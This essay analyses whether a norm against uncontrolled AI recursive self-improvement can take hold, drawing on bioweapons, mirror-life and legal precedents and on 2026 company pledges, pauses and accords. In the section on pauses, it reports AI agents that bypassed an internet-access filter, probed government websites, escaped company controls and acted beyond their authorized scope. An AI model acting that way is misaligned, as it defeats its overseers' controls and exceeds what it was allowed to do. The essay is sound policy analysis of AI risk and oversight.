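The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but it broke the treaty with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Outsiders had suspicions, but got a detailed account of the programme only after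 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

Thousands of Soviet scientists knew their country was breaching the Biological Weapons Convention because they took part in the work. But a scientist who objected risked prison, and many believed the work was necessary. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites and saw that the Americans had no such programme. He soon left Biopreparat and defected in 1992.

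Alibek's story fits Bicchieri's theory closely. He didn't want to follow a rule that he thought the other side was breaking. The visits changed his belief, and then his conduct. This suggests that even if AI inspections couldn't produce enough evidence to convict a company, they could still be useful because they might reassure its rivals that it was keeping the rule.

Most of the Soviet breach came after the legal ban, which didn't prevent it. The norm still had some effect. Hardly any government openly says it wants biological weapons, and secrecy made the Soviet programme more expensive. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value. The norm seems to have restrained governments that expected to gain little from breaking it, but not the Soviet government, which expected to gain a lot and could hide its programme.

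### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat it. They argued that nobody should try to create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work. A technical report of about 300 pages gave their reasons.

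Adamala had been working towards mirror cells herself and gave up the project. This probably made the warning more persuasive, because she was asking others to do what she had already done.

Research on mirror bacteria is a good case for a norm. The paper estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and that building one would take a large effort and a lot of specialized chemistry. Other specialists and the suppliers of mirror-image ingredients would have a fair chance of noticing such an effort. Researchers also give up relatively little by not building one. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce many of them without a living organism, and the paper supported continuing that work.

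Even here, people disagree about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the danger is distant and that restrictions could hold back useful research. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be valuable for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Warnings and recommendations aren't legally binding, and it is too early to say whether binding law will follow.

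RSI has some of the features that helped at Asilomar. Few companies can train frontier models, their researchers often know one another, and colleagues can see whether people still make the decisions. But breaking the norm could be worth billions to a company, and companies can profit from discoveries without publishing them. Abstaining would also mean giving up a method companies already use every day, whereas nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Biologists took about five years to get from Pollack's telephone call to the NIH guidelines, but Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in much less time.

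### How statute can support a norm

A legislature could strengthen the weakest parts of a norm without defining every forbidden act. Some people knew what He Jiankui was doing and stayed silent, which suggests starting with people who know about a breach. A law could name an office to take reports, forbid companies from punishing anyone who makes one, and override confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk.

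Engineers who refuse to do the work but have nothing to report need separate protection, because a company can dismiss them for refusing. A federal law from the 1970s protects people who refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to take part in research funded by the US health department. Other scientists have less protection. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor refused to work on a trial of a drug containing a lot of saccharin, which she considered unsafe. The New Jersey Supreme Court said that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused, but she lost because the Hippocratic oath, doctors' traditional code, doesn't clearly forbid such a trial. A professional society for AI researchers that wants its code to protect members would have to write it in specific terms.

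In California, where several frontier developers are based, a ban would automatically protect workers who refused to violate it, because state law already forbids employers to punish them for refusing to do something illegal. An engineer punished for refusing to launch an unreviewed training run would have a legal claim if the run broke a statute, even if prosecutors never pursued the company.

Courts can also turn common practice into a legal duty through negligence, the rule that people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what care is reasonable, judges and juries often look at what other careful people in the same business do. If most frontier developers had a person review every large training run, a company that didn't and then caused harm would struggle to defend itself. Judges in the whaling cases likewise nearly always accepted the whalers' own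 customs. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists that they might have to pay for accidents, which reportedly made some of the scientists more supportive of precautions.

Following common practice doesn't settle whether a company was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried proper radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, AI companies couldn't avoid liability by all being equally careless. But negligence law works only after someone has suffered harm and can show what caused it, and a company might be unable to pay for a very large disaster. The threat of liability could also discourage companies from writing down good practices that a plaintiff might later use against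 them.

Professional licensing makes a refusal harder to overrule. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a bridge and she refuses, her employer can't go ahead with them without finding another licensed engineer who is willing to risk their licence. A statute could also require a licensed engineer to approve large training runs, and a licensing board could then discipline an engineer who approved changes without reading them. Medical boards already judge doctors' conduct without a complete list of everything a doctor might do wrong.

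But AI researchers have no such profession yet. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Deciding what a licensed AI engineer should know would be hard, because experts disagree about how to make these systems safe. Established companies could also use the licence against smaller competitors, as critics fear they will do with other AI rules.

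Penalties can damage a norm if people start to treat them as prices. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The parents had apparently felt some obligation to the staff, and stopped feeling it once they could pay. A modest fine for skipping human review could have the same effect on an AI company's managers, who might treat it as a business expense. Suspending the licence of the person who signed would be harder to treat that way.

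## Norms among AI companies and researchers so far

Legislators can strengthen a norm more easily than they can invent one, so it matters whether people in AI already have a norm against uncontrolled self-improvement. They often talk as if they do. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes that line against him. In November he called full RSI dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". But a norm also requires people to act on what they say and to expect the same of others, and there is much less evidence that they do either.

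### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, staff from nearly a dozen AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and eventually more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

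The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

Nobody who signed the open letter promised to slow down, refuse a task or vote against a training run. Mowshowitz calls it the most important open letter in years, but notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparation, not for any change of pace now. He thinks this was the right way to get so many signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed, but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take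 and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking.

The letter required nothing of the companies and contained nothing an outsider could check. Signing probably took little courage either, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development, Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

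Still, norms depend on what people believe about each other, and the letter changed those beliefs. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for this without waiting for the government. An engineer with private doubts now knows that more than a thousand people at her company and its rivals share some of them.

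Unfortunately, she has also learned that they don't expect anyone to hold back. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and the letter makes nearly the same point. Someone who follows a norm only if others do would take that as a reason to carry on.

### Pauses, delays and a resignation

Some companies have gone further than signing letters. The table covers the main cases from August to November 2026.

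| What the company did | Why | Who outside could check | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (August) | Attack on Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as public reports show | Two weeks of that training |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Agents had got around its controls | Nobody, as far as public reports show | Unknown, since it gave no end date |
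| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Anyone can see that it isn't on sale | Sales from October onwards |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training (November) | More time for safety and security work | METR's embedded team, presumably | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause covered training to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. The September pause was broader and came after an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected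 the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses probably cost OpenAI a lot, which makes them better evidence than a letter. But OpenAI was trying to contain agents that had escaped its controls, and a company would want to do that even if it didn't object to self-improvement. The September pause interrupted the self-improvement loop in one respect, because a model that can't use tools can't run experiments, but that seems to have been a side effect.

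Anthropic's delay is closer to what a norm against uncontrolled RSI would require. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. He says the extra time let Anthropic move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The internal delay matters more for RSI than the release pause.

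But six weeks is a small delay at Anthropic's current speed. Suppose an advance that used to take 24 weeks now takes 12, which is roughly what METR's estimate of doubled progress implies. With a six-week delay it takes 18, so the next model still arrives sooner than at the old pace. The real delay may be shorter, because researchers and their agents can keep improving the plan for the training run while they wait.

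The financial cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading. That doesn't suggest investors were alarmed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Individual researchers can also act on a norm by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). NDTV reports that he left before his equity vested, so the decision presumably cost him a good deal of money. However, his warning was about advanced AI in general, and public reports don't show that he left because of self-improvement in particular.

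Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, also believes that AI could kill everyone, and puts the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, but he has stayed at the company. Someone with this fear could reasonably resign, or could reasonably stay because a safety researcher who leaves can no longer make the models safer. But these different choices mean that researchers with the same fear don't agree on what they should refuse to do.

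### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
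- an internal team to make sure the monitoring works
- assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee all of this

The accord emphasizes cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems. None of the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions self-improvement. A company could hand all its research to AI agents and still keep its commitments, as long as it monitored the agents and they didn't hack into any systems.

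The accord also leaves checking largely to the companies. It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor it likes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. That description is generous, since an audit could satisfy the accord with far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

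Signing probably required little change from the large developers, because they already tested and monitored their own models. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could be the most useful part of the agreement, because a norm on research automation needs a place where rivals can work out the details and find out what the others are doing. The signatories also concede that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

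### Self-improvement as an open ambition

Researchers show little sign of a taboo on self-improvement. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI research conference, was due to host a workshop on RSI. The magazine Foom reported that the organizers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the magazine that this was "unconscionable", and that researchers were treating the subject like "some random, arcane math problem". The workshop's proposal and website said little about safety. Mingchen Zhuge, its main contact, agreed that the organizers could have made safety clearer and said nobody wants AI to get out of control. But he thought RSI was at an early stage and wanted to encourage many approaches to it.

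Zhuge has a point, since nearly all published work on self-improvement is about agents that get better at a fixed test. The workshop is therefore weak evidence that researchers approve of *uncontrolled* RSI. It is better evidence that young researchers can expect listing RSI on a CV to help their careers, whereas biologists can no longer count on work on mirror bacteria to help theirs.

Companies are just as open about wanting to automate AI research. IFP notes that this is an explicit goal for several of them, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation could come by 2028. Inside the companies, social pressure seems to favour more automation. An Anthropic employee quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) describes "leaning hard into claudifying" and not having written any code for five months. The employee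 was boasting to their employer, which suggests that this didn't break a norm there.

The Future of Life Institute has collected evidence against Anthropic in particular. In 2023, Anthropic warned publicly that using advanced AI in AI research could speed up progress dangerously, while promising investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a leaked presentation. Before going public in 2026, the company disclosed that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code and that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of telling investors that RSI is its "competitive advantage".

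The institute is campaigning against Anthropic and chose its examples to support that campaign. A company that sells shares also has to disclose its risks, so a sentence in the filing about accelerating progress may be a warning, an advertisement or both. Even so, a firm that believed its peers would despise it for automating research would be unlikely to show investors the figures.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

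Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute says the rewrite also removed important tripwires for recursive self-improvement.

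The new position, a promise to pause only when well ahead, is coherent, since a pause by one company achieves little if a rival is a month behind and won't stop. But the promise does nothing in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. It also weakens other companies' reasons for restraint. A norm survives as long as each company thinks enough of the others will comply, and the company best known for caution has announced that it won't keep complying alone.

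Four months later, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that full RSI might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). The company included itself among the laboratories that should prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called this "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company didn't plan to take. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic.

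Marcus was partly wrong. In November Anthropic did delay a training run, although it no longer had a pledge that might have required it to. From 2023 to 2026, nobody could be sure that the company's written commitments would hold if they ever became hard to keep. For both reasons, it is risky to judge a company by its policy documents.

### Amodei's Race to the Top

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how one company's good behaviour can spread to others. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his account, a company adopts a responsible practice, and a researcher with several job offers chooses that company because of it. Amodei asks such recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes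 seen the same happen with customers and the media.

He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It should work as markets do, because companies copy a practice when losing staff costs them more than adopting it. In a hypothetical example, a company loses 20 researchers a year because it lacks a practice that a competitor has adopted. If each researcher is worth $10 million to the company, it would gain $200 million a year by adopting the practice too. It would therefore pay $20 million for outside evaluators, but it wouldn't accept a delay that costs $1 billion.

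Within three months of Anthropic's scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These documents were fairly easy to write. The promise to stop if necessary is harder to keep, and it has fared less well. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop the following year.

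Embedded evaluators are the theory's best recent case. Amodei proposed them in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that his company would adopt them too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't commit to anything. OpenAI's evaluators may not have started yet. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research was only days old in early December, and no rival seems to have matched it by then.

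OpenAI's pauses were a bigger sacrifice than any of these practices, but the Race to the Top doesn't explain them. OpenAI paused because its own agents had misbehaved, not because it was losing recruits to a more careful company.

RSI is a particularly hard case for the theory. Customers care whether a model is reliable and keeps their data safe, but a bank that buys Claude gets the same product whether people or agents designed it. If full RSI went wrong, the harm would fall on everybody, so no single customer has much reason to pay extra to avoid it. Recruits may even push companies toward RSI, since many researchers want to work with the most powerful agents available.

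Amodei also admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. Outsiders can't easily test the second claim, because it depends on how fast other companies would have gone without Anthropic. If Anthropic extends its waiting period to 60 days and loses something by it, its rivals will either do the same or catch up, and their response will make it clearer whether the theory can restrain RSI.

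### Pressure from outside the industry

People outside the companies have also tried to create a norm. On September 14, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted companies to limit risky uses immediately, strengthen their controls and share what they learned from safety incidents, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*.

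A week later, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders had endorsed. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

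The leaders say that AI must stay "under human direction, oversight and control", which full RSI would arguably violate, but they never mention self-improvement. Testing before deployment would also come too late for RSI if it meant only testing before public release. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that the declaration doesn't ask for a slowdown. It isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It therefore launched without the governments that have the most influence over frontier developers.

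Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute replied that these were excellent first steps but not enough. Citing Türk, he said countries should press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield companies from liability in return for cooperation. Brakel didn't specify how governments should press companies. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could start by asking suppliers how much of the suppliers' research is still reviewed by people.

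In November the institute turned to public shaming. Its founders joined the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, several Nobel laureates, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face in a statement against Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Anthropic's flotation went ahead and broke records. Amodei announced the delayed training run and the 14-day wait less than two weeks after the statement, but there is no good evidence that the statement influenced him. The run had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided to postpone it before the statement came out.

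Shaming can discourage disclosure. Much of the institute's case comes from Anthropic's own essays, a share filing and a METR report that Anthropic made possible by opening its records. Companies that disclose less are harder to shame, so if critics mostly punish the company that publishes its figures, others will keep theirs private. The norm won't last long if nobody can tell who is following it.

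### Codes, conferences and earlier pledges

No major professional society or AI conference seems to have a rule that names RSI. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, comes fairly close. Under it, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and should not deploy a system with unpredictable risks unless they keep reassessing those risks. But the code was written in 2018 with products in mind, and an agent that only works inside a laboratory may not count as "deployed". The code would also do little to protect a researcher who refused to launch an unreviewed training run.

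Researchers have made two statements that do name self-improvement. In 2017 a group met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under one, systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio among them, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

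Neither the Asilomar principle nor the Beijing statement has become a working norm. Nobody keeps a list of breaches, and no company seems to have lost staff or standing for ignoring them. The Asilomar principle permits RSI under strict measures but doesn't specify any, so every developer can claim to comply. The Beijing statement is much clearer, and it has the advantage that Chinese scientists helped write it.

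### What a usable norm would have to say

An engineer can follow a norm only if she can recognize a breach from where she sits, and it should tell her what to do about one. It also has to apply to companies that are behind as well as to those in front. The 2026 debate offers at least three candidates, paraphrased here:

- *No AI company should carry out full RSI.* (Amodei)
- *AI companies should limit their use of RSI now, until research has made it safe.* (Türk and Brakel)
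- *A company whose research automation passes an agreed threshold should move people and chips into safety work or into uses of existing AI.* (adapted from IFP's proposal for governments)

Nearly every company could now accept the wording based on Amodei, because none claims to be doing full RSI, but this also means the wording is untested. Nor does it make clear when full RSI begins. If a company removes its reviewers one at a time, its staff may never agree that it has crossed the line.

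Brakel's version has the advantage that it would affect what companies do now. But a company could let its agents do 95% of the work and still count as limiting them, and no one has said what research would count as making RSI safe. Even the people in Conitzer's working group who were worried about RSI couldn't agree on the conditions.

The IFP version would be the easiest to check once someone set a threshold. The companies could choose one at the meetings they agreed to under the White House Accord, such as a certain share of changes to a frontier model that no person has read. Rivals would have no reason to trust a company unless it published its own figure or let an evaluator confirm it.

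The Beijing red line suggests a simpler norm that could be in force before anyone agrees on a number: *nobody starts a frontier training run until a named person has approved what the agents changed and can explain it to a colleague.* Companies would still argue about how good the explanation has to be, and agents could help write it. But an engineer told to launch a run could ask who that person is, question them, and decline if the answers make no sense.
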